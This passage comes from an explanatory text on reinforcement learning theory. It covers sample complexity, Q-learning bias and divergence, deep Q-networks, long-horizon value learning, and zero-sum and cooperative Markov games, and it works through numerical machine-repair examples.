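Convergence in the limit doesn't tell an agent how much data it needs. The cleanest setting for this question gives the agent a simulator that can draw a next state for any state and action, so exploration is not an issue. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be the largest acceptable error. Up to logarithmic factors, the minimax number of samples, which is what the best method needs on the hardest problem of a given size, is of order

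|S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ε²).

The factor |S||A| counts the state–action pairs, and 1/ε² appears because averaging n samples shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√n. The bound grows with the third power of H = 1/(1 − γ), rather than the fourth that the simulation lemma suggests, because the next value can't vary by H at every one of H steps. If it could, estimation errors from n samples of each pair would add up to about H²/√n, and n would have to be about H⁴/ε². But the variances at successive steps add up to roughly the variance of the total reward, which is at most about H². The average variance per step is therefore at most about H, so the errors add up to only about H√H/√n, and about H³/ε² samples of each pair are enough.

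*Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) showed that the simplest approach reaches this rate. The agent draws the same number of samples for every pair, estimates the transition probabilities by counting, and solves the estimated MDP as if it were correct. The only logarithmic factor is log(|S||A|/δ), where δ is the probability of failure, and no method that fixes its sample counts in advance can improve on this by more than a constant factor. A 2013 paper had claimed the same lower bound for methods that choose where to sample based on earlier results, but Zurek and Chen found gaps in its proof.

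These formulas describe how the amount of data required grows, but they greatly overstate how much an easy problem needs. With the constant in Zurek and Chen's theorem, learning the machine's values to within 1 with 95 percent confidence would take about 800 million samples of each state-action pair.

Plain Q-learning scales worse with 1/(1 − γ) than the best methods. In *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2021) proved that it needs on the order of |S||A|/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples, up to logarithmic factors, improving on the fifth power of 1/(1 − γ) in the best earlier bounds. They also constructed an MDP with four states and two actions for which the fourth power is unavoidable with the usual step sizes. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the number of samples required by 10,000 for Q-learning and by 1,000 for the best methods. When each state has only one action,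 Q-learning takes no maximum, and Li and colleagues showed that it then achieves the third power.

The upper bound of Li and colleagues applied to errors ε of at most 1. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) extended it to every ε up to 1/(1 − γ) with a simpler proof. According to *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026), the same weakness explains why its own bound for long-run average reward falls short of the best possible rate.

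Modified versions of Q-learning can remove the extra factor. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* describes one that averages the successive tables and another that reduces the noise in each target. The second keeps a reference table and uses many samples to estimate that table's Bellman update accurately. Later samples are needed only to estimate the difference between the updates of the current table and the reference table. For example, if the current values are above the reference by 1 in Good and by 1.2 in Worn, the noise in the target for running a Good machine falls from ±2.79 to ±0.09.

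Counting transitions requires storing up to |S|²|A| probabilities, while Q-learning stores only |S||A| numbers. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether a method that uses so little memory can be optimal for every problem size and accuracy level.

### Overestimation

The maximum in the target makes Q-learning overestimate values. Suppose the true values for a worn machine are 25.28 for running and 25.86 for repairing, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low, independently of the other. The larger estimate is 27.86 in half of all cases, 27.28 in a quarter and 23.86 in a quarter, which averages 26.72. This is 0.85 above the true maximum, although neither estimate is biased. In general, the expected value of a maximum is at least the maximum of the expected values, and usually more.

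Bootstrapping then spreads the error to other estimates. If the maximum in every state were too high by b, the action values would settle γb/(1 − γ) above the truth, or about 7.7 for b = 0.85 and γ = 0.9. In practice, the bias is larger where estimates are noisier, so it can also lead the agent to favour actions it knows little about. Chen and colleagues interpret the extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) as a measure of the harm overestimation does.

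Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and updates one of them at random at each step. When it updates Q₁, it lets Q₁ choose the next action but takes the value of that action from Q₂:

r + γ Q₂(s', a*), where a* maximises Q₁(s',a').

A random error that makes an action look best in Q₁ is then unlikely to appear in Q₂ as well. In the example above, repairing has the higher value in Q₁ three times out of four, so the average value from Q₂ is 0.75 × 25.86 + 0.25 × 25.28, or 25.72. The estimate is now 0.15 too low on average, instead of 0.85 too high.

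In *Smoothed Q-learning*, Barber (2023) notes that double Q-learning provably converges but is sometimes slower, and proposes replacing the maximum with an average. Li and colleagues considered it unclear whether double Q-learning needs fewer samples than plain Q-learning.

### Why approximation can make the values diverge

A table of Q-values is impossible for large problems, so the agent has to compute them from a limited number of parameters θ, for example with a weighted sum of state features or a neural network. An update for one state then changes the values of others, which lets the agent generalise, but the convergence proof for tables no longer applies. Watkins showed in 1989 that Q-learning may fail to converge without a table.

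Learning can become unstable when it combines bootstrapped targets, function approximation and off-policy data. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, call this combination the deadly triad.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an example with two states, x and y, and no choice of actions. State x leads to y, y leads back to itself, and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The agent estimates V(x) as θ and V(y) as 2θ, which is correct when θ = 0. Each update adds to θ the product of the step size, the gap between target and estimate, and the state's feature (1 for x, 2 for y).

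Let γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and θ = 1.

- An update at x has the target 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the estimate 1. The gap is 0.8, so θ rises to 1.08.
- An update at y also has the target 1.8, but the estimate is 2. The gap is −0.2, so from θ = 1 the update would lower θ by 0.1 × 2 × 0.2, to 0.96.

An agent that follows the process visits x at most once and then stays in y, where θ shrinks by 4 percent at each step, so the values converge to 0. But if the data contain x and y equally often, each pair of updates multiplies θ by 1.08 × 0.96, or about 1.037. After 100 pairs, θ is about 37, and it keeps growing. With small step sizes, the estimates diverge whenever more than a third of the updates are at x. The lecture note's version uses a γ of 0.99 and takes 99 percent of the data from x.

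Removing any one of the ingredients solves the problem here. If the agent stored values in a table, V(y) would shrink to 0 on its own and V(x) would follow. If it used observed total rewards instead of bootstrapped targets, every target would be 0. If its data came from the process itself, nearly all updates would be at y.

The Bellman operator is still a contraction in this example. It turns the values (1, 2) into (1.8, 1.8), which lowers the largest error from 2 to 1.8. But the agent can represent only pairs of the form (θ, 2θ). The closest such pair, by least squares with equal weights, is (1.08, 2.16), so fitting raises the largest error to 2.16, more than it was before the update.

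Leemon Baird had published a similar counterexample in 1995. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as five outer states that all lead to one inner state, with data that cover all six states equally and parameters that grow without bound. The survey contrasts this with TD-Gammon, a successful backgammon program that also used approximation and bootstrapping but learned from its own games, played under the policy it was evaluating. The survey claims that any two of approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning are safe together. That is too strong in general, because *Learning to Play* (2026) cites a case in which on-policy training also diverged.

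As a remedy, Baird also proposed minimising the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation by ordinary gradient descent. This converges, but it can settle on different values. Other convergence guarantees require restricting the data or modifying the algorithm. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2008) gives conditions under which Q-learning with weighted features converges while the agent collects data with a fixed policy. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a provably stable variant that truncates the values and holds its targets fixed for a while. The number of samples it needs grows as 1/ε², but the approximation leaves some error. Unmodified Q-learning with approximation still lacks a full theory.

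### Deep Q-networks

In 2015 researchers at DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games from screen images. It estimated Q-values with a neural network, bootstrapped its targets and learned from old data, so it had all three parts of the deadly triad. Two additions made training stable enough to work.

A target network is an older copy of the Q-network that supplies the values in the targets. For parameters θ and an older copy θ̄, the training loss for a single transition is

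(Q_θ(s,a) − [r + γ maxₐ' Q_θ̄(s',a')])².

The original DQN replaced the copy at fixed intervals. Many later systems move it a small fraction of the way towards the current network after every update. In both versions the targets change slowly, which gives the network time to fit them.

A replay buffer stores past transitions, and the network trains on random samples from them. Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so training on them in order would make the network adapt to whatever has just happened. Random sampling prevents this, and storing transitions allows each one to be used many times. Watkins and Dayan pointed out in 1992 that replaying the same episodes without end amounts to solving the MDP estimated from those episodes instead of the real one. Replay also assumes that old transitions still describe the environment, which is no longer true once other agents have changed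 their behaviour.

A target network does not remove the danger of divergence. In the two-state example with equal amounts of data, suppose the agent fits θ completely to the fixed targets before it updates the copy. Each round then multiplies θ by 1.08, as in the least-squares calculation, so the values still diverge, but more slowly. At γ = 0.8 the factor would be 0.96, and the values would converge.

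### Why a small Bellman error can hide large value errors

During training, one can measure the temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the gap between an estimate and its target. The true value error is usually unknown. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, relate the two for a deterministic chain of H steps without discounting. If e_t is the TD error at step t, the value error at the start is exactly

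e₀ + e₁ + … + e_{H−1}.

If each of 1,000 steps has an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the squared loss is only 0.0001, but the value of the first state is off by 10. If the errors are random and independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error in that value is √1000 × 0.01, or about 0.32. Discounting limits the accumulation to about 1/(1 − γ) steps.

Random transitions can also make the loss large when the values are accurate. At the exact solution for the machine, the target for running in Good is 2.79 above or below the estimate, so the average squared TD error is 7.8. Baird's remedy can therefore give wrong values when it uses a single sampled next state, because it can lower the loss by making the values of Good and Worn more similar than they really are.

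In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) measured TD errors and value errors on a "combination lock" with up to 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one action leads forward and the other leads back to the start, and every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end. They compared ordinary DQN with a version whose targets add up 64 observed rewards before using an estimate. The two had similar TD errors, but ordinary DQN had much larger value errors, which grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and different learning rates helped little or not at all.

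### Scaling value-based learning to long horizons

In a 2025 essay, *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Seohong Park wrote that one-step TD learning had no known real-world success on the scale of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo or large language models. Reinforcement learning for language models mostly adjusts the policy directly, using fresh data from the current model.

Park and colleagues tested whether more data would close this gap. They trained four standard methods on simulated robot tasks with up to a billion stored transitions, a thousand times the usual amount. The tasks included moving eight cubes in sequence and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. None of the methods solved all the tasks, and all failed completely on the eight cubes. Performance often levelled off well below full success, even with networks of up to 591 million parameters. The same methods could solve versions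 with fewer objects, which suggests that the length of the tasks was the main obstacle.

Targets that span several steps often helped considerably. An n-step target adds up n observed rewards before it uses an estimate, so errors pass through fewer estimates on the way back to the start. But the target also reflects whatever the agent in the data did during those steps. If the owner's records show a worn machine running when it should have gone for repair, a two-step target for running in Good is too low by 0.9 × 0.59, or 0.53.

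Xu and colleagues express this trade-off in an approximate formula for the squared error at the start:

(H/n) × (average squared TD error) + (1 − 1/n)² H² × (average loss per recorded action)².

With H = 1,000 and an average squared TD error of 0.0001, one-step targets give an error of about 0.32. Ten-step targets reduce the first term by a factor of ten. But if each recorded action loses 0.001 on average, the total error rises to about 0.91.

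*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) keeps one-step targets and uses longer stretches of data only as a check. On average, acting optimally from the start is never worse than following the recorded actions first and then acting optimally. The method therefore adds a penalty when an early value is lower than the recorded rewards plus a later estimate imply, or when a later value is too high to fit the earlier ones. Because the inequality holds only on average, a single lucky record can push a correct value up when transitions are random.

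Xu and colleagues instead decide at each step whether to extend the target. Their method continues through a recorded action only if the action's current estimated value is at least as high as that of the best of several alternatives sampled from a model of the recorded behaviour. On six groups of robot tasks lasting 500 to 4,000 steps, it reached an average success rate of 74 percent, compared with 62 percent for the method of Abraham and colleagues and 49 percent for fixed eight-step targets. A version that chooses short sequences of actions reached 81 percent. The gain came from choosing which targets to extend. Surprisingly, 77 percent of the targets still covered just one step, and none covered more than six.

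These results show progress on long tasks, but the humanoid in the giant maze still succeeded only about 29 percent of the time. On the combination lock, the error of one-step learning grew about a thousandfold when the horizon grew from 512 to 4,096, even with perfect data. It would have grown only about threefold if the TD errors had stayed equally small and independent, so they must have become larger or stopped cancelling.

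Larger networks can also help by producing better targets. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) found in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* that training small networks on large batches of data lowered the TD error on the training data but raised it on new data. Large networks could use larger batches without this problem. To find the cause, Fu and colleagues trained separate networks only to copy the targets. Even large ones did poorly on new data when the targets came from a small network, while small ones did fairly well with targets from a large network.

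Researchers can sometimes forecast the benefit of more computing power from small experiments. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) used relatively small models to forecast how much data and computation are needed to reach a given performance. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) also fitted scaling laws, but argues that they do not exist for arbitrary environments, so a forecast that works for one task may fail for another.

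## Several agents: joint actions, shared rewards and opposed rewards

In a Markov game, n agents observe the same state at each step, and each chooses an action without seeing the others' choices. The list of their actions, a = (a₁, …, aₙ), is the joint action. Together with the state s, it determines the probability P(s'|s,a) of each next state s' and a reward rᵢ(s,a) for each agent i. With n = 1, the model is an ordinary MDP.

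Suppose the owner now shares the machine with a second user. When the machine is Good, the second user decides how roughly to treat it. When it is Worn, the second user earns nothing and has no choice. The owner's rewards and repair decision are the same as before.

| State | Owner | Second user | Owner's reward | Second user's reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run | Gentle use | 6 | 3 | Worn with probability 0.2, otherwise Good |
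| Good | Run | Hard use | 6 | 5 | Worn with probability 0.8, otherwise Good |
| Worn | Run | None | 2 | 0 | Worn, for certain |
| Worn | Repair | None | −3 | 0 | Good, for certain |

If agent i expects a value Vᵢ(s') from each next state, then the joint action a is worth

rᵢ(s,a) + γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) Vᵢ(s')

to that agent. These payoffs define a one-step game at s, the stage game. An agent may play a mixed strategy in it, which means choosing an action at random with fixed probabilities. A stationary policy gives one mixed strategy for each state.

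### The induced MDP

If all the other agents keep fixed stationary policies, agent i faces a single-agent problem. Let π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|s) be the probability that the others choose the actions a₋ᵢ in state s. Averaging over their choices gives

P̄(s'|s,aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|s) P(s'|s,aᵢ,a₋ᵢ),

r̄(s,aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|s) rᵢ(s,aᵢ,a₋ᵢ),

where both sums run over a₋ᵢ. These averages are all that agent i needs, because it chooses before it sees what the others do and cares only about expected rewards. Together with γ they define an MDP, the induced MDP. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, use the same construction for two opponents.

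The Bellman optimality equation of the induced MDP is

V(s) = max over aᵢ of [r̄(s,aᵢ) + γ Σₛ' P̄(s'|s,aᵢ) V(s')].

A greedy policy for the solution of the induced MDP's Bellman optimality equation is a best response to the others' policies. Because the induced MDP is an ordinary MDP, no policy does better against them, even one that remembers the whole history.

If the second user is gentle half the time, the machine wears out with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, so the induced MDP is the same as the original machine's. At γ = 0.9 the owner's best response is to repair, and the values are again 32.07 and 25.86. Repairing is worthwhile only if the wear probability is below 31/45, which means the second user must be gentle more than 5/27 of the time, or about 18.5 percent. The owner should never repair if the second user is always hard on the machine.

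The averaging requires the second user's policy to be stationary. Suppose instead that the second user alternates between gentle and hard use. This user is also gentle half the time, but an owner who remembers the last use can predict the next use, so the state must include the next use. At γ = 0.9, a Good machine is worth 32.80 to the owner before gentle use and 31.00 before hard use.

The second user also has an induced MDP, and its best action depends on whether the owner repairs. Finding policies that are best responses to each other is a further problem, with a simple answer when the agents' rewards are identical or exactly opposed.

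### Shared rewards

When all agents receive the same reward r(s,a), a Markov game has a Bellman equation almost identical to that of a single agent:

V*(s) = maxₐ [r(s,a) + γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) V*(s')].

The only change is that a is now a joint action. A central planner who chooses every agent's action faces an MDP, so all the single-agent theory applies. In particular, some deterministic policy is optimal.

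If the owner and the second user pool their income, a Good machine earns 9 under gentle use and 11 under hard use. At γ = 0.9 the best plan is to use the machine gently and repair it whenever it wears out, which gives V*(Good) = 71.69 and V*(Worn) = 61.53. One step of hard use in Good, followed by the best plan, would be worth 68.20. The extra income of 2 does not make up for the more frequent repairs.

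The number of joint actions makes the planner's problem difficult. If each of n agents has k actions, each state has kⁿ joint actions. With 20 users who each choose between gentle and hard use, the planner must compare about a million joint actions in Good, although the machine has only two states.

Even a complete solution does not determine how the agents should act if they choose separately. Garrido-Merchán points out that reducing the problem to joint actions preserves the optimal value but not the information about which of several optimal joint actions each agent will pick. Suppose two partners own the original machine and each can order a repair. One order costs what it did before, so the partnership's reward is −3. If both order, they pay twice and the reward is −6. If neither does, the machine stays Worn and earns 2. In Worn, the two optimal joint actions are those in which exactly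 one partner orders, and both are worth 25.86.

Even partners who know Q* exactly may not know which of them should order. If each tosses a fair coin to decide, they both order and pay twice a quarter of the time, and nobody orders another quarter of the time. This lowers the value of a worn machine from 25.86 to 21.84. A rule agreed in advance, such as "the older partner orders", restores the higher value, but such a rule does not come from the Bellman equation. Agents that must learn one from experience can fail.

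Improving one agent's policy at a time can also stop short of the best joint policy. Suppose that a repair works only if both partners take part. If neither does, a worn machine is worth 20, and if they repair it together, it is worth 25.86. A partner who tries alone loses money without fixing the machine, so neither can improve the result by changing only their own policy. A planner who maximises over joint actions finds the joint repair immediately.

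The reduction also assumes that all agents see the same state. When they see different things, a planner can't assign a joint action to each state, because perhaps none of the agents knows the current state. Garrido-Merchán also describes an exact reduction for this case. Its states are probability distributions over the hidden state and everything the agents have observed and done. Updating these distributions requires the true transition and observation probabilities, so the reduction suits planning much better than learning.

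### Opposed rewards and the value of a stage game

In a two-agent zero-sum game, the first agent gains exactly what the second loses, so one reward r(s,a,b) describes both. The first agent chooses a to maximize the total discounted reward, and the second chooses b to minimize it.

Consider first a game with a single step and a payoff matrix M, in which the first agent picks a row and the second a column. If the first agent plays a mixed strategy x, it can be sure of at least the lowest expected payoff in any column. The best guarantee is

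val(M) = maxₓ min_b Σₐ x(a) M(a,b).

The second agent can likewise look for the mixed strategy that puts the lowest limit on the first agent's payoff. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees are equal. This number, the minimax value of the game, is what each agent can secure even if the other knows its mixed strategy. In rock-paper-scissors it is 0, and both agents secure it by playing each action a third of the time.

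Shapley's equation applies this value to the stage game at every state:

V*(s) = val [r(s,a,b) + γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a,b) V*(s')].

The expression in brackets is a matrix with one row for each a and one column for each b. The equation is the Bellman optimality equation with val in place of the maximum. If the second agent has only one action in every state, the matrix has a single column, val is the maximum of its entries, and the equation reduces to the single-agent equation.

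### Why Shapley's operator is a contraction

Let T now be the operator that maps a guess V to the right-hand side of Shapley's equation. T has both properties of the Bellman operator that the proof for one agent used.

T is monotone because raising some of the values V(s') cannot lower any entry of the stage matrix. Each mixed strategy x of the first agent then guarantees at least as much as before, so the best guarantee cannot fall.

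Adding a constant c to every value raises every entry of every stage matrix by γc. The payoff that each mixed strategy guarantees therefore rises by γc, and so does the largest guaranteed payoff.

By the same argument as for one agent, these two properties imply that

‖TU − TV‖ ≤ γ ‖U − V‖,

and Shapley's equation has exactly one solution.

That solution is also the value of the whole game. If the first agent plays an optimal mixed strategy for the stage game at V* in every state, the second agent faces an induced MDP in which it tries to minimize the total. In each state s, the lowest one-step payoff it can reach, with V* as the value of what follows, is V*(s), because the first agent's mixed strategy guarantees exactly this much. V* therefore solves the Bellman equation of the induced MDP, and no policy of the second agent can push the total below V*. The same argument with the roles exchanged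 shows that the second agent can keep the total from exceeding V*. Both agents have optimal policies that are stationary, though not necessarily deterministic.

### A game with an irrational value

A game with one state shows how the equation works. Each agent has two actions. If both choose their first action, the first agent earns 1 and they play again. If both choose their second action, the first agent earns 1 and the game ends. If their choices differ, it earns 0 and the game ends. The stage matrix is

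| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 1 + γV | 0 |
| Second row | 0 | 1 |

The second agent wants to avoid a match, so any predictable choice by the first agent earns 0. The first agent should choose the first row with a probability x that makes both columns equally good for it:

x(1 + γV) = 1 − x.

Both sides equal V, so x = 1 − V. Substituting this gives

γV² + (2 − γ)V − 1 = 0.

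At γ = 0.9 the positive solution is V = (√4.81 − 1.1)/1.8, or about 0.607. The first agent plays the first row only 39 percent of the time, even though a match there is worth 1.55 instead of 1. To limit that larger payoff, the second agent also plays the first column only 39 percent of the time.

Value iteration from 0 gives 0.5, 0.592, 0.605 and 0.607. Near the solution, each sweep reduces the error by a factor of about seven, much more than the guaranteed reduction of 10 percent, because the agents play again only 15 percent of the time.

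The number √4.81 is irrational, although every reward and the discount factor are rational. Therefore, no method that uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and comparison can compute V exactly for this game. A program can still approximate V to any desired accuracy, or decide whether it is above a given threshold. In an MDP with rational rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor, V* is always rational, because an optimal deterministic policy gives it as the solution of a linear system.

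Neither agent needs to randomise when only one of them has a choice in each state. The stage matrix then has a single row or a single column, so val is a maximum or a minimum. Such games are called turn-based, or games with perfect information. Lu and colleagues write the operator for them with a maximum at the first agent's states, a minimum at the second's and an average at states where chance decides. Picking an action that attains the maximum or minimum in each state gives both agents optimal deterministic policies.

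The shared machine has this form, so if the second user's only aim were to reduce the owner's income, Shapley's equation would be

V(Good) = 6 + 0.9 min{0.8 V(Good) + 0.2 V(Worn), 0.2 V(Good) + 0.8 V(Worn)},

V(Worn) = max{2 + 0.9 V(Worn), −3 + 0.9 V(Good)}.

The solution is V(Good) = 24.88 and V(Worn) = 20. The hostile user always uses the machine hard, and the owner never repairs it.

### Minimax-Q

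In 1994 Michael Littman turned Shapley's equation into a learning method, in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Minimax-Q keeps an estimate Q(s,a,b) for every state and pair of actions. After observing both actions, the reward r and the next state s', the agent updates

Q(s,a,b) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a,b) + α [r + γ val Q(s',·,·)],

where Q(s',·,·) is the matrix of estimates at s'. This is Q-learning with val in place of the maximum. To compute val, the agent solves a small linear program. It looks for probabilities x(a) and the largest number v such that Σₐ x(a)Q(s',a,b) ≥ v for every b. Q-learning only has to find the largest of a few numbers, so each of its updates is much cheaper.

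The minimax-Q target does not include the opponent's policy, and the rewards and transition probabilities for each pair of actions are fixed. The fixed point therefore does not change, even if the opponent changes its behaviour throughout training. In 1996 Littman and Csaba Szepesvári proved that minimax-Q converges under essentially the same conditions as Q-learning. The agents must try every pair of actions in every state infinitely often, so an opponent that never tries some action can still prevent the estimates from converging.

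Littman tested the method on a simple form of soccer. Two players move on a four-by-five grid, and one of them has the ball. Each player moves in one of four directions or stands still, and the program carries out the two moves in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the other player gets the ball. A goal earns 1 for the scorer and −1 for the opponent. With γ = 0.9, earlier goals are worth more.

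A deterministic attacker is easy to stop in this game, because a defender who knows the next move can always block it. Littman trained two players with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, for a million steps each. One of each pair trained against a player that moved at random, and the other against a learner using the same algorithm. Each policy then played for 100,000 steps against several opponents, with a 10% chance of the game ending in a draw at each step. The table gives the share of wins among games that ended with a goal.

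| Trained with | Trained against | Random opponent | Hand-written opponent | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | Random player | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q | Minimax-Q | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning | Random player | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0.0% |

Littman trained each challenger, a Q-learner, to beat one finished policy. Because that policy no longer changed, the challenger was solving an induced MDP. Both deterministic policies, including the one with the best record against the hand-written opponent, lost every decided game to their challengers. A policy that does well against one opponent may therefore still be easy for another to exploit.

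The minimax-Q players also lost more than half of their games against challengers. The game is symmetric, so an exact minimax policy would win at least half of its games against any opponent. The players had therefore not learned an exact minimax policy after a million training steps.

A minimax strategy can also earn much less than a best response against a weak opponent. In the game with value 0.607, suppose the second agent always chooses the first column. A best response is to choose the first row forever, which is worth 10 at γ = 0.9. The minimax strategy earns 0.607, because it earns the same against every opponent.

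### Planning for the worst case

In a robust MDP, a single agent knows only a set of possible transition probabilities and looks for the policy with the best worst-case value. This is a zero-sum game against a second player, usually called nature, which chooses the probabilities from the set.

Suppose there is no second user and the owner knows only that the wear probability p is between 0.2 and 0.8. For given values of Good and Worn, the worst p is at one end of the range, since the owner's expected value changes linearly with p. The robust Bellman equation is therefore the same as the equation for the hostile second user, with the same values of 24.88 and 20, and the optimal policy is never to repair. If p is really 0.5, this policy lowers the owner's expected value by 5.86 when the machine starts worn.

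Nature's choice in one state must not restrict its choices in others. This condition, called rectangularity, lets the agent find the worst case separately in each state. The condition would fail if a single unknown temperature determined both how fast the machine wore out and how often repairs failed. Choosing the worst temperature separately in each state could then combine a wear probability and a failure probability that never occur together.

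Grand-Clément connects two versions of the condition to two kinds of game. If nature can choose the transition probabilities separately for each state and action, the problem corresponds to a game with perfect information. Nature can react to the action, so the agent gains nothing by randomising. If nature instead chooses the probabilities for all actions in a state together, under a common limit, the problem corresponds to a game with simultaneous moves.

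In that second version the agent may have to randomise. Suppose that two firms can repair the machine at the usual price, and that p is known to be 0.5. Each repair may now fail and leave the machine Worn. The owner knows only that the two firms' failure probabilities add up to at most 0.4. If the owner always hires the same firm, nature gives it the whole 0.4, and a worn machine is worth only 14.59, less than the 20 it is worth if the owner never repairs it. If the owner tosses a coin between the firms, the chance of failure is at most 0.2 however nature divides the 0.4, and the guaranteed value rises to 21.02, so repairing is worthwhile only if the owner randomises.

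For both versions the operator is still a γ-contraction, because it has the same two properties as Shapley's.

### Why policy iteration can go in circles

Value iteration works for zero-sum games as it does for MDPs, but policy iteration is harder to extend to them. In an MDP, each new policy is at least as good as the last in every state, so no policy occurs twice. The values in a game can rise or fall from one iteration to the next, because the first agent's change of policy pushes them up while the second agent's pushes them down.

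Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed the most direct version in 1969. It solves the stage game in every state at the current values, fixes both agents' strategies, evaluates the pair by solving V = r + γPV, and repeats. It can fail even in a one-state game with γ = 0.9. The table shows payments to the first agent, who chooses the row.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, and the game ends | 1, and they play again |
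| Bottom | −1, and they play again | −1, and they play again |

The value of this game is 0. The first agent can guarantee itself at least 0 by always playing Top, and the second can keep the first from getting more than 0 by always playing Left.

Start with the guess V = 10. The stage matrix is then

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 10 |
| Bottom | 8 | 8 |

The first agent plays Bottom, which secures 8, and the second plays Left, which makes Top unattractive. If they do this forever, the first agent earns −1 at every step, so the evaluation gives V = −10. At V = −10 the stage matrix becomes

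| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | −8 |
| Bottom | −10 | −10 |

Now the first agent plays Top and the second plays Right. If they always do this, the first agent earns 1 at every step and the evaluation gives V = 10 again, so the method alternates between 10 and −10 forever. Value iteration starting from 10 gives 8, 6.2, 4.58 and so on, and reaches exactly 0 at the seventh sweep.

The evaluation step causes the problem because it assumes the opponent will never react. Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp's version fixes only the first agent's policy and solves the second agent's induced MDP completely. In the example, the second agent's best response to Top is Left, so the evaluation gives 0 and the method stops. The guaranteed value never falls from one round to the next, but each round requires solving a whole MDP instead of one linear system. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in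 Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (Badger, Huang and Petrik, 2026) notes that this can make the method slower in practice than value iteration.

In 1991 Filar and Tolwinski proposed a remedy that needs less computation. The 1969 method is a form of Newton's method for making the Bellman residual TV − V zero, and they stabilised it in a common way, by taking a shorter step when the full one does not reduce the residual enough. This works in the example, because the residual has size 2 at both 10 and −10, so the full step does not reduce it, while half the step lands exactly on 0.

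Filar and Tolwinski's proof that their method always converges was wrong. Badger and colleagues show that it can loop forever even in small games, and that it can end with policies arbitrarily far from optimal. Their own algorithm, Residual Conditioned Policy Iteration, keeps the method's fast steps and adds an adaptive correction. It provably converges for both games and robust MDPs, and its worst-case computational complexity matches that of value iteration. In their experiments it was several orders of magnitude faster than other methods guaranteed to converge.

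### The complexity of turn-based games

For decades, turn-based zero-sum games had an unusual position in complexity theory. Deciding whether a state's value is at least some threshold is in both NP and coNP, the classes of problems whose "yes" and "no" answers, respectively, have short proofs that can be checked in polynomial time. A suitable deterministic policy for the first agent proves a "yes", because fixing it leaves an MDP for the second agent that can be solved in polynomial time. A policy for the second agent proves a "no" in the same way. Membership in both classes suggested that a polynomial-time algorithm might exist. Linear programming was also known to be in both before a polynomial-time algorithm for it was found in 1979.

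Such algorithms are known for a fixed discount factor. Littman obtained a polynomial bound from value iteration. Thomas Dueholm Hansen, Peter Bro Miltersen and Uri Zwick later proved that Hoffman–Karp-style policy iteration is strongly polynomial for turn-based games when γ is fixed. As with one agent, the bound grows with 1/(1 − γ), so it is not polynomial when γ is part of the input. Dorfman and Zwick still described that case as unsolved in October 2026, in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*.

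In a discounted turn-based game, anyone who knows the values can find optimal policies by looking one step ahead. But Dorfman and Zwick show that with long-run average rewards, even in games without chance, finding optimal policies from the values is as hard as solving the game from scratch. A finite delay doesn't change the average, so an action can lead to a state with the right value without bringing the agent any closer to earning it.

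The first breakthrough for the general turn-based case came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, judged that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. A catalogue of the results in that field, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), includes quasipolynomial algorithms for turn-based games with long-run average rewards. According to Lu and colleagues, the algorithm finds the states with a value of at least zero in

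2^(O((log L)²))

steps, where L is the length of the input. This is roughly L raised to a multiple of log L, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2^L. Subtracting a threshold from every reward turns the test for zero into a test for any other value. Daniel Andersson and Miltersen had already shown how to convert discounted games into games with long-run averages and back in polynomial time, so the result covers discounted turn-based games too.

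A polynomial-time algorithm followed within two months. It finds an optimal strategy in a zero-sum stochastic game with perfect information, and Kalai listed it among recent results on 28 November 2026. This result settles the turn-based case, including the hostile user of the machine and robust MDPs that specify a range for each transition probability. Lu and colleagues have an algorithm that is strongly polynomial when the number of states where chance decides is fixed. The exponent can double with each additional such state, so the guarantee is useful mainly for games with very few of them.

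### Simultaneous moves remain harder

The November algorithm applies only to games with perfect information, where no agent has to choose without knowing the other's current action. It therefore does not cover games with simultaneous moves, such as the one with value about 0.607. That game's value is also irrational, so it cannot be written exactly as a fraction.

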